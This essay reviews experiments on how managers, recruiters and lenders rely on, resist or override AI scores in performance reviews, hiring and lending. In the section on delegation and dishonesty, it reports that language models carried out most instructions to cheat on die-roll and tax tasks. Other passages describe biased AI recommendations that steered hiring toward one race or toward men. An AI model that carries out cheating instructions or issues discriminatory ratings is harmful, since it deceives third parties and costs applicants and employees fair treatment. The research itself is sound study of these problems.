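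Mechanical objectivity in this sense restrains the observer. It removes one source of error, the observer's wishes, but it can produce a worse picture. Similarly, an employer that replaces a manager's rating with a score removes her favouritism but also loses what she knows about the employee that the score leaves out. Whether the score is an improvement depends on whether her favouritism distorted the rating more than her knowledge improved it. For predictions that can be checked against a measured outcome, the studies comparing formulas with experts suggest that the score is often better.

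In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter, another historian of science, argues that officials adopt numbers mainly when outsiders distrust their discretion, and that strict rules of calculation are often a sign of a weak institution. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis largely because it had to defend its dams and other water projects against powerful opponents. British actuaries in the mid-nineteenth century were more secure, and they told Parliament that no fixed formula could replace their judgement.

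A manager who must defend a rating of 2 is in much the same position as the Corps. If she tells the employee that she thinks he had a poor year, he can question her judgement. HR may doubt it too, knowing that managers tend to rate generously. If she can say that the system rated everyone in the same way, the argument is no longer about her. The owner of a small firm who answers to nobody needs this defence less. If Porter is right, AI scores should spread fastest where managers have to justify themselves most, which may not be where the scores are most accurate.

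The comparison is limited because the Corps' opponents could go through its calculations and dispute its assumptions about the value of preventing a flood. A chatbot's score of 2 comes with no calculation to dispute, so it protects the manager without opening the decision to the same scrutiny.

### Saving effort and avoiding a hard conversation

A manager may let the score decide for reasons other than believing in it, most obviously to save work. The workload alone can explain why an employer with 10,000 applications uses software.

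There is little experimental evidence on this motive in management. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest. It gave people the slightly tedious job of reporting ten die rolls and let some of them hand it to a machine. Only about half of those did. In two later studies, where participants had both done a task themselves and delegated it, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. These results show that people don't hand over every dull task they can. They don't show what people do under pressure of work, because reporting ten die rolls takes only a minute or two, whereas five careful performance reviews can take a day.

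A manager may also want to avoid telling someone that he has done badly. She could blame the AI score ("the system gave you a 2"), or she could ignore it and give him a 3. The best experiment on this found that raters often ignored the score and gave a higher rating.

In *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*, published in *The Accounting Review*, Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that produced a customer relationship score. The algorithm recommended a high rating to some managers, chosen at random, and a low one to others. About 60% used the algorithm when its rating was high, and about 42% when it was low. Reluctance to use the low rating was associated with concern about damaging the relationship with the employee. The managers didn't think the algorithm was technically flawed (UNSW BusinessThink,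 *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*).

So managers accept an AI score more readily when it is favorable. A company that checked only how often they used the tool would miss this. If half of its staff deserved low ratings, it would see a usage rate of about 51% and might conclude that managers were undecided about the tool. But the good ratings would have the algorithm's support, while managers would raise many of the poor ones.

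Lin, Cheng and Humphreys also let managers adjust the final rating, which made no difference to how often they used a low one. Letting them change the weights on different parts of the customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63% and eliminated the gap with high ratings. According to UNSW BusinessThink, this worked because managers felt they understood how the algorithm reached its result. Neither the time they spent adjusting it nor a general sense of autonomy explained the change.

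Letting each manager set the weights for each employee weakens the argument that the score is impartial, because the company no longer applies one rule to everyone. Dana's 59 can become a 71 because her manager likes her. The researchers' other suggestion, a committee that compares ratings across managers, would help to catch this. The percentages are fairly rough, since the 242 people were split into small groups across several conditions. The employee was also hypothetical, and the gap might well be wider with a real one, who could be hurt or angry.

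A second experiment found little sign that people use algorithms to escape unpleasant decisions. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine predicting the performance of ten software engineers. Some were told that high scorers would be promoted, others that low scorers would be dismissed. All could hand the predictions to an algorithm. About 25% did so for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the participants never had to face the person dismissed, so the study provides less evidence about that conversation than about the decision itself.

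### Shifting blame and heading off complaints

Handing a decision to a machine seems to reduce the blame when it goes wrong. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this with 149 people in a German laboratory. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's payment. For some the delegate was another person, and for others an algorithm that made errors as often as the people in the room. The participant whose payment was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the decision-maker had delegated and on the outcome.

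After a failure, people who had used their own answers got an average bonus of about €0.85, and people who had delegated to the algorithm got about €1.30. Delegating to another person made almost no difference (€0.73 against €0.83). When the outcome was good, delegating to an algorithm had no clear effect on the bonus.

The effect is small, and the result for algorithms only just reached statistical significance. Feier and colleagues also compared each kind of delegation with doing the task oneself, which is weaker evidence than comparing the two directly. Participants didn't seem to exploit the leniency. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, and their choice depended most on how badly they thought they had done on the puzzles. This suggests that lighter blame is often an unplanned side effect of using a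 machine, though managers who have seen a colleague escape blame by saying "the system decided" may learn to delegate for that reason.

A related motive is protection against complaints, and the most relevant evidence is about hiring. Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies in which people read about discrimination against women by either an HR specialist or an algorithm, based on a real Amazon tool that gave CVs one to five stars. When the algorithm discriminated, people were less outraged and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable, mainly because they saw less prejudice in an algorithm than in a person. Even tech workers in Norway who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were less outraged by the algorithm. The effect weakened when the programmers were men at a company with a reputation for sexism, presumably because readers could then suspect the programmers.

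Participants followed the impartiality argument when they judged the harm less severe because they saw no prejudiced mind behind it, although the women in both versions lost the same opportunities. A discriminatory score might therefore draw fewer complaints than an equally discriminatory recruiter, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that an employer's tool is fair. But the participants were giving opinions about a story, and a judge applying the law might be much less forgiving.

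The same distance may make it easier for a manager to do something that she would be ashamed to do directly. In the main experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents and ten sixes would earn 60. The share of honest participants depended heavily on how they made the reports:

| How the participant made the reports | Approximate share who were honest |
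|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Gave a machine an exact rule for each roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | 50% |
| Set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

Participants who set the dial towards profit never had to specify a false report. The figure of 15% may overstate the dishonesty, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, and some people may have seen the middle as a reasonable compromise. But the pattern was much the same in a second study, where participants could choose whether to delegate, and it persisted when the dial had different labels.

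The closest equivalent in a performance review would be a tool with a strictness setting. A manager who needs to cut the bonus bill could raise the setting without deciding that a particular employee deserved less. On this evidence, a chatbot is less of a temptation. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating. In the die-roll task, there was no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from people, though they requested slightly more from machines in a similar task about declaring income for tax.

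The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out about 60% to 95%, depending on the task. Developers have since replaced all four models, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, a colleague might refuse a manager's request to write an unfair review, and using a chatbot could remove that obstacle.

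### Evidence that people distrust algorithms

A large body of research has found that people can also be reluctant to rely on algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described this reluctance as *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make predictions became less willing to use it, even when they could see that it predicted better than they did. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily than the algorithm's.

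Maasland and Weißmüller found the same effect in their German study, though it was only about a third as large as in the original work. About 30% of participants let the algorithm decide when they hadn't seen it perform, compared with about 15% after ten practice rounds. Avoiding the algorithm wasn't much of a mistake here, because Maasland and Weißmüller had designed it to be about as accurate as the participants, and both missed the true performance score by about 20 points out of 100.

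In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise the estimate. People moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference was weaker when they chose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Experts in forecasting relied less on the advice, which made their estimates less accurate.

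These results conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg, Minson and Moore's participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found aversion mainly after people had. In performance reviews, no outcome can show that a rating of someone's "promise" was wrong, so managers may never see the failures that would make them wary. They could end up trusting AI most for judgements like these, where they have the least evidence that it works.

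*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. If this holds in the workplace, managers would probably be warier of an AI rating for cultural fit than of a credit score. But people's sense of what is subjective was easy to change. Trust in algorithms for a task rose when the researchers presented it as one that benefits from measurement. An HR system that records every employee's performance as a number from 1 to 5 may have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

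These findings may no longer hold now that chatbots are common. Maasland and Weißmüller collected their data in 2018. The UNSW study seems to predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because the abstract of *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, a conference paper from the month before, reports what looks like the same experiment. In most of this work, "an algorithm" was something unfamiliar that a researcher described to participants in a few sentences. Many managers now use a chatbot daily and have seen it do well at other tasks. In Resume Builder's survey, large majorities of the managers who used AI to manage people used it for raises and promotions, which is hard to reconcile with a strong aversion to AI in subjective matters. But people can use a tool for convenience without trusting it much, so the survey can't settle the question.

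### The fear of being seen to rely on AI

A more recent experiment found a reason for avoiding AI that has little to do with its accuracy. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to categorise images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then switch. An HR specialist would evaluate the workers, and 30% of them would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. For one group, the specialist saw only the accuracy of each worker's final answers. For another, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

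Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when this was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, because they turned down good advice without getting better at spotting the bad. They did this even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be in the same AI-assisted task. Telling them the specialist already knew of their good record didn't help.

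The workers mostly feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. The share who wanted the public feedback on their profile to praise their confidence in their judgement more than doubled when that feedback was going to mention their use of AI. Their fear was realistic. Almog later had returning workers evaluate one another, with their own pay depending on picking an accurate partner. On average, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

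A manager could lose some respect for relying on AI and still escape some of the blame when a rating goes wrong. Hiding Behind Machines found that people are blamed less when a machine fails, but its observers were responding to a bad result. The observers in Almog's experiment were deciding who was good at the job, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Managers may behave differently, because image categorisation has right answers and involves no judgement of people. If they have the same fear, it probably won't stop the manager who pastes her notes into a chatbot, because the HR system shows only her name beside the ratings. But the fear would give her a reason not to mention the chatbot. Almog cites research in which even students answering a university survey under-reported their use of AI, and a manager whose authority rests on her judgement has more to lose by admitting that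 she uses it.

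## Over-reliance on scores in hiring and lending experiments

A manager who distrusts AI scores in general may still enter the one on her screen. Researchers have tested how far people defer by giving them scores or recommendations and recording their decisions. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people choosing whom to interview followed a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. In another, professionals choosing between two applicants hardly followed the AI, even though following it would have earned them more money. Part of the confusion comes from using "reliance" to mean several different things.

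### Good and bad reasons for following advice

Suppose a company and its support staff have agreed on a target of 40 tickets a week. An AI tool rates one employee "below target", and his manager enters that rating. Whether she deferred too much to the tool depends on what she knew and why she entered the rating.

- *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. The manager has a report showing that he closed 43 tickets a week, but she assumes that the tool must have counted better.
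- *Anchoring* is the pull that a number has on someone's own estimate, wherever the number came from. She would have guessed 45 tickets, but the tool's figure is 35, so she guesses 39. A colleague's figure of 35 might have had the same effect.
- *Justified reliance* means following advice because it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement. She has no figures of her own, and the tool's counts have matched the records for two years.
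- *Over-reliance* means following advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement or the evidence would have been better. The employee did meet the target, and the report on her desk would have told her so.
- *Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits one's prejudices. She accepts "below target" for the employees she dislikes and checks the figures only for the ones she likes.

Automation bias and anchoring may cause over-reliance. A manager who accepts a tool's first wrong rating in two years has over-relied on it only if she had some reason to doubt it. Selective adherence is hard to spot in overall figures, because a manager who accepts half of the tool's ratings may be judging each one on its merits or accepting those that fit her prejudices.

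For a subjective judgement such as cultural fit, nobody can prove over-reliance in a single case, but researchers can measure how much the AI's advice changed people's decisions. To show over-reliance, they have to set a task with a right answer or look across many cases for a pattern that a fair process wouldn't produce, such as a preference for one race.

### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, a common measure of deference is the *weight of advice*:

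weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

"First" is the person's rating before seeing the advice. If a manager starts at 3, the AI's rating is 5, and she settles on 4.5, the weight is (4.5 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way towards the AI's rating. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the AI's rating. If she had started at 5, the formula would divide by zero, and if she had started at 4.9, a tiny change in her rating could produce a very large weight.

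A weight of 0.75 isn't too high or too low in itself. If her errors and the AI's are independent, and neither tends to rate too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate result is

best weight = (her typical error)² / ((her typical error)² + (the AI's typical error)²)

If she and the AI both typically miss by one point, the best weight on the AI's score is 0.5, so her weight of 0.75 was too high. If the AI typically misses by only half a point, the best weight is 0.8, and she should have moved slightly further. Nobody can work out either error for a rating of someone's "promise", or say whether 0.75 was too much.

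For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, researchers can count how often people switch to the AI's answer after giving a different one. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged whether a loan applicant was creditworthy from eleven facts, such as income and credit history, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. An analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covered only the 206 cases, from 27 people, where the first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching by about 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level of confidence would have had about a 37% chance at one point higher.

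Agreement alone is much weaker evidence. Suppose a manager ends up with the AI's rating for 90 out of 100 employees. If she would have given 80 of them the same rating anyway, the AI accounts for only ten, and those ten changes may have been improvements. *From Text to Trust* (2025) accounts for agreement that would have happened anyway by including people who never saw the AI's advice and calculating how often they happened to agree with it when it was wrong. Only agreement beyond that baseline can be due to the advice.

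Asking for a first answer may also affect the result, since people who have just committed to an answer may be slower to change it. And the method leaves out the manager who pastes her notes into a chatbot, because she never gives a first rating from which to calculate a weight.

### A biased AI and equally qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied people who saw an AI's recommendations alongside CVs. The analysis covers 1,526 scenarios and 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth lacked the qualifications. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

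Wilson and colleagues wanted the four qualified candidates to be equally good, so they had ChatGPT-4o write eight work histories for each job, asked other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. They then added candidates' names and memberships in student and ethnic associations to signal race. All the candidates appeared to be men.

Participants had to pick three people, and Wilson and colleagues discarded any scenario in which someone picked the unqualified candidate (about 15% of them). In every remaining scenario, the participant had chosen either both White candidates and one from the other group, or the reverse. Each participant did one round without AI, one with neutral simulated recommendations, one with moderately biased ones and one with severely biased ones. The moderately biased recommendations either copied the preferences that three real language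 models had shown in a test with similar CVs or reversed them. The severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

| AI's recommendations | Picked both White candidates, high-status jobs | Picked both White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
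| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, people chose fairly evenly. The difference between the 41% and the neutral condition could be due to chance. With a severely biased AI and a high-status job, about nine in ten people chose candidates from whichever group it favoured. With a moderately biased AI, people's choices were about as skewed as its recommendations. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

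A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. For high-status jobs, people who called the recommendations poor still became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White ones. People who said the recommendations weren't important to them changed their choices by only about 4 points when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it. These comparisons were exploratory, but in light of them, a manager's assurance that she doesn't rely on the AI seems to be weak evidence.

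The 90% figure also doesn't show that people would accept a worse candidate because an AI recommended him, since the AI never recommended the unqualified one. The qualified candidates were equally good, so a participant with no preference could reasonably have used the AI's recommendation to break a tie. But a large employer will face many near-ties, and an AI that breaks them all in favour of one race would cause serious discrimination, even if each choice looked reasonable by itself.

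Nobody in the experiment got or lost a job, the participants earned a flat fee, and they saw yes-or-no recommendations, whereas many real tools give scores. The participants chose evenly without AI, but people in other settings may not. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) showed 720 loan officers in Egypt past loan applications with randomly assigned names. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when it had a man's name, and the gap was concentrated in low-quality loans. An employer or lender that drops its AI can't assume the people who replace it will be fair.

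Wilson and colleagues also had some participants, chosen at random, take an implicit association test before reading the CVs. In this test, people sort words and pictures at speed, which shows how readily they link racial groups with high or low status. According to the paper's abstract, taking the test first can make people 13% more likely to select candidates who go against common stereotypes about race and status. The 13% figure doesn't measure a drop in the AI's bias or in how often people followed the AI.

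The figure comes from trends in who was chosen for which jobs. People who took the test first showed a 13.0% higher preference for Black candidates and a 12.7% higher preference for Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. Their preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs was 12.6% lower, which counts as less stereotyped but does little to help Asian applicants for those jobs. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on the gap between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The trends also combine rounds with and without AI, so they don't show that the test helped anyone resist a biased recommendation.

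### Professionals who followed neither system much

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Before that, 528 members of the public had played the part of applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, which served as the measure of job performance. Each also received a loan of experimental money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the repayment as the criterion for lending.

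The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicant they chose had performed or repaid well. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided without AI. The rest also saw grades from either a "generic" AI system, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, or a "fair" one, which ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

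Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. The Commission's own summaries of this result seem to conflict, but the paper by Gaudeul and colleagues shows that both are true. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the human overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) describes them as just as likely to follow either system. The researchers measured how often participants chose an applicant as the gap between the two applicants' grades grew. When an applicant was two grades ahead, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of them would have preferred the same applicant without any grades, so not all of the extra five points are due to the AI.

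This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. Human oversight didn't cancel the generic system's bias, even though the overseers knew about it and mostly decided for themselves. The fair system didn't remove bias by nationality.

If the aim was to earn money, the main error was *under-reliance*, or rejecting advice better than one's own judgement. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either system, but they rarely did, so they earned no more with AI than without it. But following the generic system would also have meant favouring men because they were men, and an employer might reasonably want its staff to refuse. Moral objections probably don't explain much of the result, though, because participants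 were just as reluctant to follow the fair system.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. Participants may simply have been following their own stated preferences, which affected their choices by about the same amount with the fair system, the generic system or no system. Someone who prefers male applicants will often choose the man anyway, and so will often agree with an AI that prefers men. To show selective adherence, researchers would need to find that the same advice influences people more when it suits them. An experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys came closer to showing this, because managers used high recommended ratings more than low ones, but those managers seemed to be avoiding a difficult conversation rather than acting on prejudice.

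### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions by making people careless. In his model, a recruiter can follow the AI without effort or work to judge the candidate herself. Suppose that reading an application carefully always gives her the right answer, but she would accept up to a 20% risk of a mistake to avoid doing it. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it is too risky, so she reads the application and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she follows it and is wrong 15% of the time.

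To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications were based on data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision was either right or wrong. He randomly assigned recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each. The table gives approximate results for the other 32, calculated by adding Dell'Acqua's estimated differences to the average for recruiters without AI.

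| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with a better AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than recruiters with the worst one. But recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time spent about as long as recruiters without AI, so the difference in time came mainly from the 75% AI slowing people down. All the groups clicked on about the same number of sections in each application. The 53% for the 75% AI may not be a simple rate of agreement, because recruiters who agreed with it that rarely would have had to catch nearly all its mistakes to be right as often as they were.

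The evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions is weak. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua found a larger gap on a second measure, a ten-point scale that also gave credit for being confident when right. Recruiters scored about 7.4 with the 75% AI and 7.2 with the 85% one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the worse AI. They were more likely to depart from the AI's advice, which helped a little with the 75% version but hurt with the almost perfect one.

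Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. For every 100 applications, they must have rejected at least 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still went against it in about 15% of cases. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters who worked without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

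Collins also points out that the instructions said one of the two imperfect AIs had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected the recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. Careless reliance on a good AI is still a plausible danger, especially when the person knows something the AI doesn't. But on this task, recruiters lost more by overruling the AI than by trusting it.

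### Loan specialists and risk scores

Under-reliance also appears in lending. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or refuse simplified versions of real loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Some had no AI, some saw its risk score as a probability, and some saw only whether the score was above a threshold. Those who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 4 points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability.

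Less information led to better decisions. To see how this could happen, suppose the AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, but the loan officer has a poor impression of her. If he sees "60%", he may decide it's too close and refuse. If he sees only "above 50%", her case looks the same as one with a 90% chance, so he is more likely to approve it. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that the simpler message closed 40% of the gap between the specialists and an ideal decision-maker. This means specialists with the exact score were about 10 points less accurate than they could have been.

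In this experiment, the specialists' own impressions added nothing to the AI's prediction, so departing from it could only hurt on average. Real loan officers sometimes have information the AI lacks. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a small number of well-chosen overrides improved lending decisions. A simpler message would presumably also make people follow an inaccurate score more closely, and an officer who sees only "above 50%" has less basis for disagreeing.

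People sometimes reject a score on principle. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans, and an AI predicted the risk of default. Participants were more likely to override the AI when explanations showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers, even though its recommendation was the most profitable. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial, which suggests that participants were trying not to learn about discrimination they could profit from.

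### Why the results differ

The 90% and the 55% probably differ mainly because of the candidates. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to resist the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues' applicants differed in several ways, and the professionals had to say which of those mattered to them before they saw the first pair. They also saw a table of their own preferences. So they started with something close to a first answer, and people who are confident in their first answer seem to switch less.

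The form of the advice may matter too. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study saw a plain recommendation, while those in Gaudeul and colleagues' study saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. Dreyfuss and Hoong compared a simple signal with a detailed one in a single experiment, and the specialists who took part made better use of the simple one.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters were also professionals and mostly followed the AI that was 85% accurate, so working in the field doesn't explain much by itself. But those recruiters had practised with the AI and learned after each practice decision whether they were right. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants complained that they had no such feedback and couldn't judge how well they or the AI had done. They were also least willing to rely on AI for information about an applicant's softer qualities,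 and doubted that it could rate an interview.

Being watched could also make a difference, as it did for the freelancers in Almog's experiment. These explanations are partly guesswork, because no single experiment here varied all of these features. Researchers also need to test the AI alone to find out whether people would have done better by deferring to it more. Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial in a bank that compares loan officers with an AI assistant, loan officers without one, and the assistant alone.

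The manager who pastes her notes into a chatbot has no first rating, gets no feedback and receives a single number for each person. In these respects she is more like Wilson and colleagues' participants, who mostly went along with the AI, than like the professionals who hardly followed it. But she has worked with these five employees all year, and nobody in these experiments was judging people they knew. Knowing them could make her quicker to notice a rating that looks wrong, or more willing to accept one that confirms her existing opinion.

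## When a human override improves the decision

Suppose the manager notices a rating that looks wrong and changes the 2 to a 3. This is an *override*, a human decision that departs from the system's score or recommendation. Her change may make the rating more or less accurate. People who want a human involved in every AI score tend to assume that overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce, and for some decisions it is possible to check whether they do.

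### Counting right and wrong overrides

In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, an override swaps one answer for the other. If the override is right, the system was wrong, and the organisation gains a correct decision. If the override is wrong, the system was right, and the organisation loses one. So

change in correct decisions = right overrides − wrong overrides

Overrides help only if more than half of them are right. If 40 of 100 are right and 60 are wrong, the organisation makes 20 fewer correct decisions than if everyone had accepted the system's answers. An employer could easily miss this, because people remember the 40 successes, such as an applicant the system rejected who turned out to be excellent, and may never hear about the 60 failures.

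It is harder to improve decisions by overriding a more accurate system. Suppose a system gets 850 out of 1,000 decisions right. A recruiter who overrides 100 of them at random will correct about 15 mistakes and introduce about 85. To correct as many mistakes as she introduces, she has to pick cases where the system is wrong half the time, more than three times its usual error rate. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment whose AI was 85% accurate didn't manage this. But a recruiter who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its decisions if she overrides it only when she has information the system doesn't have.

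The rule also assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is rarely true in lending. Suppose a lender earns $500 on a loan the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on a default. A loan officer who approves applicants against the score has to be right more than ten times out of eleven to make money. If he refuses applicants the score would approve, he only has to be right more than once in eleven times. A cautious officer could therefore make the lender's decisions less accurate but more profitable.

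This arithmetic requires a criterion for judging which ratings are right. If a manager changes 20 of a chatbot's 100 ratings, HR can count the changes and see which way they went, but without a criterion it can't tell how many were right. If she raised all 20, she may have been avoiding difficult conversations, as managers tend to do with low algorithmic ratings, or the chatbot may have been too harsh.

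### What a human can add and what a human can spoil

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) gives a good example of what a human can add. HIIG, a research institute that studies the internet and society, interviewed people who work on credit decisions. They described a bank's system that sorts applications into green, yellow and red. The bank approves green applications and rejects red ones straight away, while a risk analyst decides on the yellow ones. An adviser told HIIG about two parents on parental leave. He wouldn't have expected the bank to offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker thought their situation was understandable and told him to process the application manually.

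The caseworker presumably knew that income drops during parental leave and usually recovers, which the standard process didn't allow for. People can also consider unusual collateral, or facts that nobody has entered in the system. But these parents benefited because their adviser happened to ask the right colleague, and other parents at the same bank may have had an adviser who didn't ask. Parental leave is common, so the bank could write a rule for it that helps all of them, and keep overrides for situations too rare or odd for a rule.

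HIIG also found that employees' prejudices about people's circumstances can distort decisions, and that some staff didn't know whether their bank's system used AI or fixed rules, though most used fixed rules. Employees who don't understand a system may accept or question too many of its recommendations. HIIG collected no repayment data, so its interviews show how overrides happen and what staff think of them, but not whether the loans turned out well.

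The same freedom lets in good information and bad judgement. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, put this into a simple model, in which a manager chooses whom to hire according to

manager's payoff = (1 − k) × worker's value to the firm + k × manager's own preference

The manager's preference might be for people who share her hobbies, or it might come from an honest mistake, such as trusting her own interviews too much. If k is 0, she cares only about the worker's value to the firm, and she goes against a test score only when she has learned something the test missed. If k is 1, the worker's value doesn't affect her choice. In the model, managers override the test more often if they are better informed or more biased. So we can't tell which kind of manager she is from the number of overrides, but we can from the quality of the people she hires. If managers who override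 more often hire better people, they are probably using good information, but if they hire worse people, bias or error is probably outweighing it.

### Hiring against a job test

Hoffman and colleagues applied this idea to 15 firms that hired people for a simple service job, which they couldn't name but compared to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could still hire whom they liked. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because half of them left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The test seemed to help, since people hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer than would have been expected without it.

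They then looked at 445 managers who had hired 91,000 people with the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating, and divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants. This exception rate averaged 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location. The test also lengthened employment by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at those whose rate was one standard deviation higher.

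Managers weren't randomly assigned their exception rates, so something else might explain the difference. The most serious problem is that Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, this would count as an exception even though the manager hadn't chosen to make one. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely.

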